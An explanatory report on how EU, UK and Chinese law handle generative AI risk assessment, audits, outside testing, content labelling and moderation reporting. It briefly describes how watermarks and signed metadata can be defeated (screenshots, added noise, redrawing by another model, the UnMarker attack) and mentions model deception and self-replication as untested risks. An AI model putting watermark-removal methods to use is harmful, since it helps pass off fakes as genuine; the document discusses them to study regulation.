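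In its 2024 open letter, Ofcom told providers that the ordinary duties under the Online Safety Act, including risk assessment, apply to AI tools on services the Act covers. It has no separate risk assessment method for generative AI. In its evidence on risks, Ofcom describes how people use generative AI to make child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and material for fraud. A social network with a built-in image generator should therefore consider what people could make with the tool and share.

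### Assessment and filing in China

A Chinese provider whose service needs a filing must complete a safety assessment before the public can use it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a 2025 recommended standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes the assessment. The assessor examines records of data sources, contracts and samples of training data, and can interview the person responsible for intellectual property. The assessor then tests the model with questions about the 31 risks listed in the standard.

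The provider must also show that using generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field the service covers. This requirement comes closest to the open-ended European assessments. Most of the rest of the assessment is a test against a fixed list, so it is easier to carry out but more likely to miss harms not on the list.

Bit Wise notes that the question tests in the 2024 draft do not require red teaming, which is deliberately trying to get around a model's safeguards. The AI Act requires such testing for the largest models. The draft standard also dropped an instruction in an earlier Chinese technical document for developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The final list of 31 risks does not name these dangers.

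In China, providers may hire an assessor of their choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody had done so. The authorities also run their own tests, and a poor result can keep a product off the market. By contrast, neither Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act nor the UK's Online Safety Act requires official approval before a provider introduces a new function.

The standard requires another in-house assessment after an "important" model update. Bit Wise criticises the draft for not explaining which updates are important, and the final provision uses the same vague word. The final provision also does not specify that the provider must repeat the filing. Separate rules from 2018 require a safety assessment when a service that could shape public opinion adds a relevant function, and the provider must submit the report before introducing the function.

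### Adding image editing to a chatbot

Suppose a designated chatbot with web search, available in the EU, Britain and mainland China, is about to let users edit uploaded photographs. Users cannot share anything inside the service. One risk is that somebody will upload a photograph of a colleague and ask the chatbot to make her appear naked.

#### In the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, the provider should assess the function before launch. It could hardly deny the function's "critical impact" after users on X could sexualise photographs of real people with simple text prompts, as described in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The European Commission is investigating, among other questions, whether X assessed Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems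 under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The provider might object that its chatbot, unlike X, does not spread the pictures. That could help with the risk of disseminating illegal content, but Article 34 lists gender-based violence as a separate risk, and it does not depend on dissemination. For example, a man can threaten a colleague with a fake nude he has never posted. A better objection is that editing photographs is not searching, so the function may fall outside the designated search engine. Whether it does again depends on how broadly the Commission interprets "related systems".

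To avoid Temu's mistakes, the provider would need evidence about its own editor. Suppose testers make 5,000 varied attempts to undress or sexualise people, and 50 succeed. The safeguards fail only 1% of the time, but at that rate 200,000 similar attempts by users each month would produce 2,000 forbidden pictures. The provider should also test harmless edits to beach and medical photographs, because it has to consider how its safeguards affect lawful use. It could then improve the filters, limit how users can edit pictures of real people or delay the launch.

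Whether Article 55 of the AI Act applies depends on which model edits the pictures. If a separate image model below the computing threshold does the editing, its provider probably has no duty under that article to assess systemic risks. If the chatbot's main model does it and exceeds the threshold, the provider must consider whether the new ability changes those risks. Realistic fake photographs might increase the risk of large-scale manipulation, for example, but a nude picture of one colleague would not. In either case, the separate ban on systems that make intimate images without consent requires adequate safeguards.

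#### In Britain

The new function is probably a significant change to the chatbot, but the British assessment may still not cover the main danger. The chatbot is a search service, and the illegal-content assessment for these services concerns what users encounter in or through search results, which does not include an edited photograph of a colleague.

If the provider added a public gallery, it would also have to assess the risks of a user-to-user service, including the risk that people would use the service to commit priority offences.

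#### In China

Adding a new type of output, such as images, would probably count as an important update. The provider should reassess the model, and the test questions must cover images as well as text. If the function could influence public opinion, for example by producing convincing pictures of a protest, the 2018 rules would also require the provider to submit a safety assessment before launch.

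The standard tests unauthorised use of a person's likeness less thoroughly than political content. The main question bank needs only 20 questions on likeness, so an image editor could fail all of them and still reach the required qualified rate. The questions that a model must refuse do not have to cover likeness. An editor that put real people into embarrassing pictures whenever a user asked could therefore pass the standard's tests, though the authorities' own tests might reveal the problem.

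## Audits and outside testing

A provider that assesses its own image editor may underestimate how often it makes people appear undressed, so outside checks matter. The four laws rely on different kinds of outside check.

| Check | Main example | Who chooses what to examine | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid independent audit | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act | An auditor the provider hires, within a scope set by law | Recommendations that the provider must follow or explain |
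| Regulator's inspection | Ofcom and the EU's AI Office | The regulator | Possible enforcement |
| Official test before launch | Chinese filing | The authorities | The product may not launch |
| Outside research | Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Researchers | Publication, with no direct legal effect |

### The yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires designated services to undergo an audit at least once a year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the provider has met all its duties under Chapter III of the Act, from handling notices to assessing risks, and kept any promises made under the Act's codes of conduct. The provider must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The audit does not cover the AI Act, so a good result for ChatGPT would not show that it complies with that law's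 ban on intimate images.

The auditor must be independent. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row. It also cannot sell the provider other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which sets the detailed rules, includes one-off tests of a moderation system among those services. A firm that OpenAI hired to test its filters in spring could not begin auditing ChatGPT that autumn.

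Suppose an auditor examines how a designated chatbot prevents users from undressing people in photographs. The audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It might, for example, accept that 1% of attempts succeed.
2. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, considering the service, the provider's controls and the chance of missing an error in the provider's information.
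3. It sets its criteria on the basis of the provider's benchmarks, and decides how large an error would change its conclusion.
4. It tests the internal controls and analyses other evidence. If it has reasonable doubts about compliance, it must also run tests, including on the algorithms.
5. It reaches a conclusion on each duty with "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of confidence.

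The recitals to these rules mention chat functions based on large language models, and suggest that auditors reproduce a provider's accuracy figures or use adversarial testing. An auditor could therefore write difficult prompts, send them to the chatbot, and check whether the filters' published error rates are right. But the binding text gives auditors considerable freedom to rely on documents if they have no reason for suspicion.

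A conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who finds that the provider met its 1% benchmark but considers the benchmark too lenient should choose "positive with comments". Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors could replace the provider's criteria with their own. Many audit firms and platforms had asked for this change, which makes the auditor's work more predictable but also lets the provider influence the standard it has to meet.

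One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The provider then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead. The Commission can take the results into account, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but a negative opinion is not an official finding that the provider broke the law.

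Providers can ignore an auditor's findings for some time. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026, for the second year in a row, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the site did not comply with requirements to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults.

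ChatGPT's first audit period begins when its additional duties take effect. The auditor must finish the report within a year, so by around the end of 2027.

### What the published audits show

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

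| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services included | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative conclusions on individual duties almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, because failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. This makes the overall opinion a poor way to compare services. The figures for individual duties also have a gap, since they exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

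Many of the audit failures in 2025 involved moderation. Services struggled most with Article 16(5), which requires them to tell people promptly what they decided about a notice and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on this duty. These are useful findings about users' rights, but they do not show how many illegal posts the services missed.

Audit failures are hard to count. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) lists non-compliance at eight of the first 19 services, while Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports negative conclusions for all of them except Wikipedia. The counts probably differ because Zornetta uses a "partly compliant" category that does not exist in the official rules. By her count, Booking.com complied with 33 of 80 applicable duties and failed 17, and the auditor could not reach a conclusion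 on the other 30.

Zornetta also found that only 12 of the 19 services fully complied with the general duty to report on moderation. Few auditors systematically compared these reports with the Commission's database of individual moderation decisions, though that is an obvious way to look for inconsistencies.

#### Checking the process

Auditors were much more lenient about systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only service that auditors judged negatively on risk assessment and mitigation in the first round. Most auditors checked whether a service had a documented process and whether its measures matched the risks it had identified. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new function needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular function should have had one.

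If ChatGPT's auditor worked this way, it could confirm that OpenAI had a procedure for deciding whether image editing was a critical new function without checking whether OpenAI had decided correctly. The Commission's case against Temu, by contrast, relied partly on product tests. A review of procedures would probably not have revealed the unsafe chargers.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found little sign of large-scale testing. For YouTube, the audit firm EY declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other reports. This exclusion leaves a social network's recommendation system out of the audit, and it could leave out almost everything that matters about a chatbot, because an algorithm writes every answer.

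*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors examined three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One was the ban on showing advertisements based on profiling to users the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" are under 18. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed its age classification was reasonably accurate, but gave no accuracy figures. Facebook's auditors accepted the ages users stated.

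TikTok's auditors were more open about what they could not establish. They lacked evidence that changing the recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the audit period, and they gave TikTok a less favourable conclusion. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors who admit uncertainty may produce worse results for their clients than auditors who make unsupported claims. Four reports are too few to show a general pattern, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. But the comparison does show that two positive conclusions are not necessarily equally strong evidence.

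#### Gaps during investigations

Auditors often give no conclusion on matters the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, arguing that the Commission might have important contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body for large audit firms, recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases.

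Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37. An auditor can state what its own evidence shows and add that the Commission may know more. FTI reached conclusions about X and documented failures while the Commission was investigating it. If every auditor followed the industry's advice, opening an investigation into ChatGPT's risk assessment could leave the public with less independent information about that assessment.

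The audit reports do reveal some standards that companies would otherwise keep private. Facebook, for example, considers a user to "frequently" post illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. If OpenAI's auditor published similar details about when ChatGPT restricts an account, users and researchers would have a specific standard to challenge.

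### Researchers' access to data

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from designated services to study systemic risks in the EU or assess whether a provider's measures against them are adequate. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. The Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the provider is established vets them and sends the request to the provider.

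Over-blocking is one suitable subject. Researchers could ask OpenAI for:

- a random sample of prompts that ChatGPT's filters blocked, with identifying details removed, to estimate the filters' precision
- the number of blocked prompts and answers in each language
- records of whether the model, an input filter or an output filter stopped each request
- test results from before and after changes to the filters.

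If 300 of 1,000 randomly selected blocked prompts were acceptable, the filters' precision would be about 70%. The records would also help researchers tell whether a filter wrongly blocked an answer or the model had learned to refuse the question. Silently incomplete answers would be much harder to detect, because there may be no record of what the model left out.

OpenAI could ask the coordinator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem. Detailed filter settings, for example, could help people get around the filters. Prompts are often very personal, and removing someone's name may not hide their identity if they have described an unusual illness or a dispute at work. Letting researchers analyse the data in a secure environment would address much of this concern without leaving OpenAI to choose which examples they see.

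Article 40(12) lets researchers from non-profit organisations use data that is publicly accessible on the service without going through the vetting procedure. On ChatGPT, this could include the public descriptions of custom GPTs. It is less clear whether it includes answers generated in response to a prompt, or whether researchers are entitled to send thousands of automated prompts. They may still have to test the chatbot through ordinary accounts.

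Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But a legal right to data does not guarantee prompt access. Auditors may also miss problems. Zornetta notes that the auditor FTI considered X compliant with the duty to give researchers real-time public data, although the Commission had preliminarily accused X of breaching it.

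### The AI Office and outside evaluators

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so to judge whether a provider complies, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

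The provider therefore does not choose the evaluator or the questions. This makes the AI Office's evaluation more independent than an Article 37 audit, but the AI Office does not have to carry one out every year. The evaluation examines the model, so it might show that an image model readily produces fake nudes without an output filter, but not how often ChatGPT's users could obtain one.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models promise independent external evaluations as well as their own. Qualified independent evaluators should test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. If the company finds no suitable evaluator, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when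 deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception is understandable, since few organisations can safely test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. But it weakens the promise most for the risks that are hardest to test. Signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access after release, which could reveal problems that a hurried test before launch missed.

### Ofcom's powers

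Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom decide when to examine a provider, rather than requiring a yearly independent audit. Ofcom can demand information, including by watching remotely while a provider demonstrates or tests its systems. It can also use an audit notice to require a provider to let its representatives enter the premises, examine documents and interview staff.

Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert it appoints or approves. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), such a report can help Ofcom investigate a possible breach or understand a service's risks. The provider pays the expert but cannot replace one for being critical.

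For a chatbot inside a social network, Ofcom could ask a skilled person to send test prompts, compare the results with the provider's records and explain why any filters failed. The review could cover a single concern, such as answers about suicide, rather than every duty. The disadvantage is that Ofcom must first suspect a problem or choose to investigate the service.

The UK's Online Safety Act, as originally passed, gave researchers no equivalent of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a right of access to data through regulations.

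### Official tests in China

In China, officials choose the questions for the tests they run during filing, so a provider cannot prepare its model simply by training it on the question bank from its own assessment. A poor result can keep the product off the market.

The official test therefore gives the strongest control of the four checks, but it is hard for outsiders to evaluate. The public cannot see all the questions and answers or judge whether officials treated two companies equally. Officials may also penalise an accurate answer about a politically sensitive subject. A high score shows that the model meets the authorities' expectations, but does not show that it is accurate or safe for users.

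Supervision continues after launch under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

Independent evaluators can use the standard GB/T 45654-2025 as a reference, but providers seldom hire them. CSET's translation lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted the standard. Developers know which tests are practical, but they also benefit from tests they can pass. The authorities' separate questions reduce this problem more than hiring an evaluator to repeat the standard's tests would.

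### Can outside checks be trusted?

Many critics doubt that an auditor can be independent of a client that may not hire it again. After FTI's critical first report, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the industry's guidance and withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert notes that, of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

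X may have had other reasons for the change, and auditors do reach negative conclusions about their clients. Most services received at least one, and FTI criticised Pornhub two years running. But a negative conclusion about the wording of a notice harms a client much less than one about its entire approach to systemic risk. The rules on fees and consultancy work address obvious conflicts of interest but still let the client choose its auditor. Having the regulator appoint the auditor, as Ofcom can with a skilled person, would be a more direct solution, even if the provider still paid.

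The lack of agreed benchmarks is a separate problem, because even an independent auditor needs to know what counts as good enough. Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves and accept some disagreement, much as lower courts do. This would be better than letting each company set its own standard, though a provider could reasonably complain if it failed an audit over a requirement nobody had mentioned.

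Official guidance can reduce such disagreements. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, unlike in the previous year's reports. There is no comparable guidance on how many harmful answers a chatbot's filters may miss. The Chinese standard does give numbers, but it lets the provider choose the test questions.

Finally, a filter can change the day after a test. Suppose it misses 1% of forbidden requests for eleven months, but a faulty update raises this to 10% for the twelfth. An auditor who tests it on a single day will probably measure a miss rate of 1%. If the auditor takes equal samples from every month, the average will be 1.75%, which still hides the bad month unless the report lists each month separately.

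The EU's audit rules partly account for this problem, since an audit covers a whole period and samples must take account of relevant changes to the service. Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users and observing how the algorithm responds. Researchers could apply this method to a chatbot by asking the same questions every week and adding new ones so that the developer could not prepare for them all. An auditor could then check the provider's records of each update, including whether it tested the filter before release and how quickly it corrected mistakes. Repeated questions work well for detecting a sudden change, but only the provider's records can show whether the cause was a faulty update, a deliberate new policy or ordinary variation in the model's answers.

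## Labels on outputs and reports on moderation

Lawmakers use the word "transparency" for two duties: telling people that a picture, voice or text is artificial, and telling the public how a service moderates content. A provider can do the first well but neglect the second, for example by accurately labelling a chatbot's answer as AI-written without disclosing that the chatbot left something out.

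### The four duties in Article 50

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of the AI Act's main transparency article. The article contains four duties, each with an exception for certain uses in law enforcement.

| Duty | Who has it | Other main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | It is obvious from the context |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and make them detectable as artificial | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
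| Tell people that a system is recognising their emotions or categorising them by biometric data | Deployer | None |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for artistic or satirical works; none for text under human review and editorial responsibility |

All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the second duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that nobody has to go back and label content generated before August.

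Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot meet the first duty with a notice hidden in terms and conditions or a vague phrase such as "this system uses LLMs". The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. A coding assistant for professional developers may need no notice if it is obviously an AI, but a provider can rely on this exception less easily if children or elderly people are likely to use its product.

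The second duty covers narrow tools, such as voice cloners, as well as general chatbots. The guidelines exclude source code, single words and data that only machines will read. Standard image editing, such as removing red eye, is also exempt, but adding a person or reshaping a body is not. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, guidelines and code, lists blurring and black-and-white conversion both as standard editing and as substantial alterations. Article 50 uses "or" to join the exemptions for standard editing and for changes that are not substantial, so meeting one should be enough, though a cautious provider would mark such pictures anyway.

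#### Who has to label a deepfake

A deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. According to Orrick, deployers must consider the whole likely audience, including children and people with little digital experience.

This test of realism differs from the one in the Act's ban on intimate images. A believable nude image of a real person on Mars can fall under the ban, but it might not be a deepfake, because viewers would know the scene never happened.

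Private users do not have to label deepfakes, because they are not deployers. The European Commission confirms that this exclusion covers posting deepfakes on social media. Suppose a man uses an image generator to show a colleague drunk at a party, then posts the picture to embarrass her. The picture is probably a deepfake, but he would have to label it only if he acted professionally, for example by regularly earning money from his posts.

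An advertising agency that published the same picture would need a label that people can notice without special tools, and could not rely on the provider's machine-readable mark. The duty therefore covers businesses that may have little interest in deceiving anyone, but excludes many of the private users who want to deceive. Extending it to every private joke would be hard to enforce, but the exclusion makes the provider's mark much more important.

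#### Text that needs no label

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local builder has a fraud conviction, the statement does not need a public label as long as only that user sees it. A newspaper that repeated the claim in an AI-written article would have to label the article, unless a person with relevant knowledge had reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone held editorial responsibility. Paul, Weiss adds that the newspaper would lose this exemption if AI made a substantive edit after the review.

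This exemption makes someone responsible for the article, but the reviewer may still miss the false claim. Readers also cannot treat a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the text.

### The guidelines and the code on marking

The Commission published its guidelines less than two weeks before the duties began. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only their content and left formal adoption until all translations were ready. By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered translations and described the guidelines as adopted. The delay in formal adoption did not postpone the duties, which come from the Act.

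The separate code of practice on marking and labelling is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. According to the European Commission, it had 266 signatories by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and may face more requests for information.

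The code's main requirements depend on the kind of output.

| Output | Required marks | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Open to the public |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words | Invisible watermark | Provider may limit it to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers |
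| Shorter plain text | None | No detection possible |

Many chatbot answers are shorter than 150 words, so they need no watermark. The separate duty to tell users that they are talking to AI still applies.

Detectors must normally be free to use. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for large numbers of requests if detection costs them a lot, but authorities, journalists and researchers always get free access. Paul, Weiss consider the detector an addition to the Act's express marking duties, while the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says it adds no obligations. The Commission has the better case, because Article 50 requires outputs to be "detectable" and a watermark that only its maker can read is of little use to anyone else.

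At present, a fact-checker may have to upload a picture to one provider's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could use a common system that sends each query to the right detector, or put readable information in the content that shows which detector to use.

### How marks are embedded and lost

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. Under the code, it must show whether AI generated or changed the content. It must also include a digital signature, which no longer matches if someone edits the metadata, and, where possible, a time stamp. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, believes that only C2PA, the format OpenAI uses for images, currently fits the code's description.

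A signature can show that a metadata record was changed, but not that it was removed. The man with the party picture can take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original metadata. Social networks can also remove metadata when they process uploads, and Slaughter and May point out that the code only encourages platforms to preserve it. Signatories must keep recognisable marks on content that users feed into their AI systems, and their terms must forbid users from removing marks. This ban is unlikely to stop someone who wants to deceive.

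An invisible watermark is part of the content. In an image, it consists of small changes across many pixels that a trained detector can recognise. It can survive a screenshot, compression or modest cropping, but an attacker may destroy it by adding carefully chosen noise or having another model redraw the picture.

#### Why short texts are hard to mark

A common way to label text is to slightly change the model's choice of words. Before the model generates each token (a word or part of a word), the system uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens a little more likely. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens.

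Ordinary writing with n tokens should contain about n/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Suppose the watermark raises the green share from 50% to 65%:

- An answer of 200 tokens contains about 130 green ones instead of 100. Ordinary text would reach 130 by chance less than once in 50,000 cases.
- An answer of 20 tokens contains about 13 instead of 10, which ordinary text reaches about 13% of the time.
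- If someone rewrites half of the longer answer, about 115 green tokens remain. Ordinary text reaches that number about once in 50 cases.

A university that used the last threshold on 5,000 honest essays could wrongly suspect about 100 students. This is a good reason to let providers restrict text detectors to experts at first, although ordinary readers then cannot check a suspicious article themselves.

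#### Measurements

*Missing the Mark* (Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had adequate deepfake labels. *UnMarker* (Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on image watermarks that required neither access to the detector nor knowledge of how each watermark worked. The attack cut the best detection rate to 43% even for watermarks that change an image's overall structure, which are harder to remove.

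Both studies predate the EU duty, so they do not show how well providers have complied since August. The first also does not show how many marks survive after people share the pictures. The second tested a deliberate attack, which most people who share a picture would not attempt.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If half the pictures in a feed were artificial and 40% of those still had a detectable mark, about 38% of the unmarked pictures would be artificial. Someone can also mislead viewers by copying a watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. The code leaves forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation after the marks have gone, optional because the tools are not yet good enough.

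### China's labelling rules

China has had more detailed labelling rules since 1 September 2025. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies, set out the labelling duties. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the form of the labels.

Providers must attach visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public, including chatbot text, synthetic voices and realistic images. The height of the characters in an image's label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

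Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage but do not require invisible watermarks, and the standard makes it optional to add security information that protects the label from changes. Chinese metadata can therefore be easier to alter than the signed metadata in the EU code.

#### The platform's check

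China's rules deal much more directly with what happens after someone posts the content. A platform must check the metadata of what users upload and add its own notice:

1. If the metadata shows that AI generated the content, the platform labels it as generated.
2. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that the content is artificial, the platform labels it as possibly generated.
3. If neither exists but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be generated.

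Anyone who posts AI content, including private users, must declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents.

In China, the man with the party picture would therefore have to declare it. If he took a screenshot, cropped out the visible label and said nothing, the platform would have to rely on traces it might not find. The third category also creates a risk for honest users, because a cautious platform may mark a genuine photograph as "suspected", which could discredit real evidence of police violence, for example.

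Users can also ask for a copy without a visible label. The provider may supply one once the user agreement sets out the user's labelling responsibilities, and must keep records of the request for at least six months. An advertising designer can get a picture with no visible label this way, but the provider knows who asked for it. The records could help trace a harmful deepfake, but they also reduce users' privacy.

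### Labelling plans in Britain

Britain has no general duty to label AI-generated content. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) confirms this in its summary of the UK government's March 2026 *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. The government noted that many services already had labelling technology and said it would follow practice in other countries.

In a statement on the UK Parliament website that month, it promised a taskforce to propose best practice, with an interim report in the autumn. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport did not announce the taskforce's launch until 8 December, so the timetable has slipped. Professor John Collomosse chairs the taskforce, and Dr Milly Zimeta is vice-chair. Its members will come from technology companies, the creative industries, online safety and civil society. They will examine how services present and label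 AI content, and will make recommendations to the government.

The taskforce cannot impose labels. The government's new power over AI services probably doesn't extend to a general labelling rule, because it concerns illegal content and most AI pictures are lawful. British users will still see many labels, since large providers are unlikely to remove them just for Britain.

The table shows who would have to act if the man posted the party picture in each place.

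| | EU | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator's provider | Machine-readable mark | Hidden label and usually a visible one | No labelling duty |
| Man who posts it privately | No labelling duty | Must declare it | No labelling duty |
| Social network | No general duty; the largest may label deepfakes to reduce systemic risks | Must check and add a notice | No labelling duty |

A label does not make an otherwise unlawful picture lawful under EU, UK or Chinese law. For example, even a perfect watermark on a fake nude would not help the provider comply with the EU's ban on intimate images made without consent. A label also doesn't show which filters checked the picture.

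### Reports under the Digital Services Act

Public reports are the main source of general information on moderation in the EU. The yearly reports under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act must give error rates, the number of official orders and user notices, the moderation that providers did on their own initiative and the complaints they handled. Platforms also report figures on out-of-court dispute settlement and suspensions. Designated services must report every six months and give more detail on their moderation staff.

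OpenAI must publish its first report on ChatGPT as a designated service within two months after its stricter duties start. It already has to publish user numbers. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT search had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 159.1 million reported around the time of its designation.

#### What OpenAI counts

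In its report for 2024, OpenAI describes a range of measures:

- closing accounts
- preventing users from sharing a conversation, or disabling an existing link
- blocking a reported search result
- limiting who can find or use a custom GPT
- removing posts from its forums.

The list does not include refusing a request or withholding a finished answer, which are probably the measures ChatGPT's users encounter most often. OpenAI tells users on a help page that it may "block the model from responding to your prompt".

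Under the narrow reading of the Digital Services Act's definition of content moderation, a provider could justify leaving the model's own refusals and the output filters out of its moderation reports, but it could hardly justify leaving out the input filters, because prompts come from users.

The official templates sort moderation measures into restrictions on visibility, payments, the service and the account. These categories suit social networks, but a blocked prompt does not fit well into any of them. Providers could easily count blocked prompts and withheld answers, because a separate tool makes each decision and can record it. Refusals are harder to count because they are ordinary text and a model may decline only part of a request.

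OpenAI stated that all the moderation it did on its own initiative in 2024 was based on its terms. It checks content against its own rules first, and assesses it under the law only if the content breaks none of those rules and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. OpenAI could therefore report a low number under "illegal content" even if users provided a lot of it.

OpenAI reported a 42% improvement in an internal accuracy score that combines precision and recall. Without the starting value, readers cannot tell how many mistakes remain.

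#### How to read the figures

The Commission's templates have since made the figures easier to compare, at least in form. OpenAI used them in its report for 2025, which covered ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of its video generator Sora. OpenAI received no orders from member states under the relevant provisions that year. The cover letter explains several counting rules that can mislead a quick reader.

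OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of the service, so the number of suspensions includes users who never lost access. If OpenAI removes a post and closes the account, it counts two actions for one piece of content. It lists notices under the category the sender chose but acts on the category it considers correct, so dividing the actions in one category by the notices in that category would not give a reliable rate of justified complaints.

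The median response times need to be read even more carefully, because OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. For example, one subcategory might have 9,000 notices and a median of 40 hours, while two others have ten notices each and medians of one and two hours. The published median for the whole category would be two hours, even though almost all the notices were in the subcategory with the 40-hour median.

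OpenAI's transparency page separately lists 620 government requests for non-content user data, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. It also gives the number of child-safety reports to NCMEC, but does not distinguish illegal uploads from attempts to generate new material. These figures are useful for judging privacy and cooperation with the police, but of little use for judging how often ChatGPT's filters stop a lawful question.

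### Reports by the largest services in Britain

The Online Safety Act requires yearly transparency reports only from services that Ofcom places in its top categories. The first reports are due in 2027. One category covers general search services with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, so it could include ChatGPT's search function. A small companion app would not have to report, even if it had much weaker filters.

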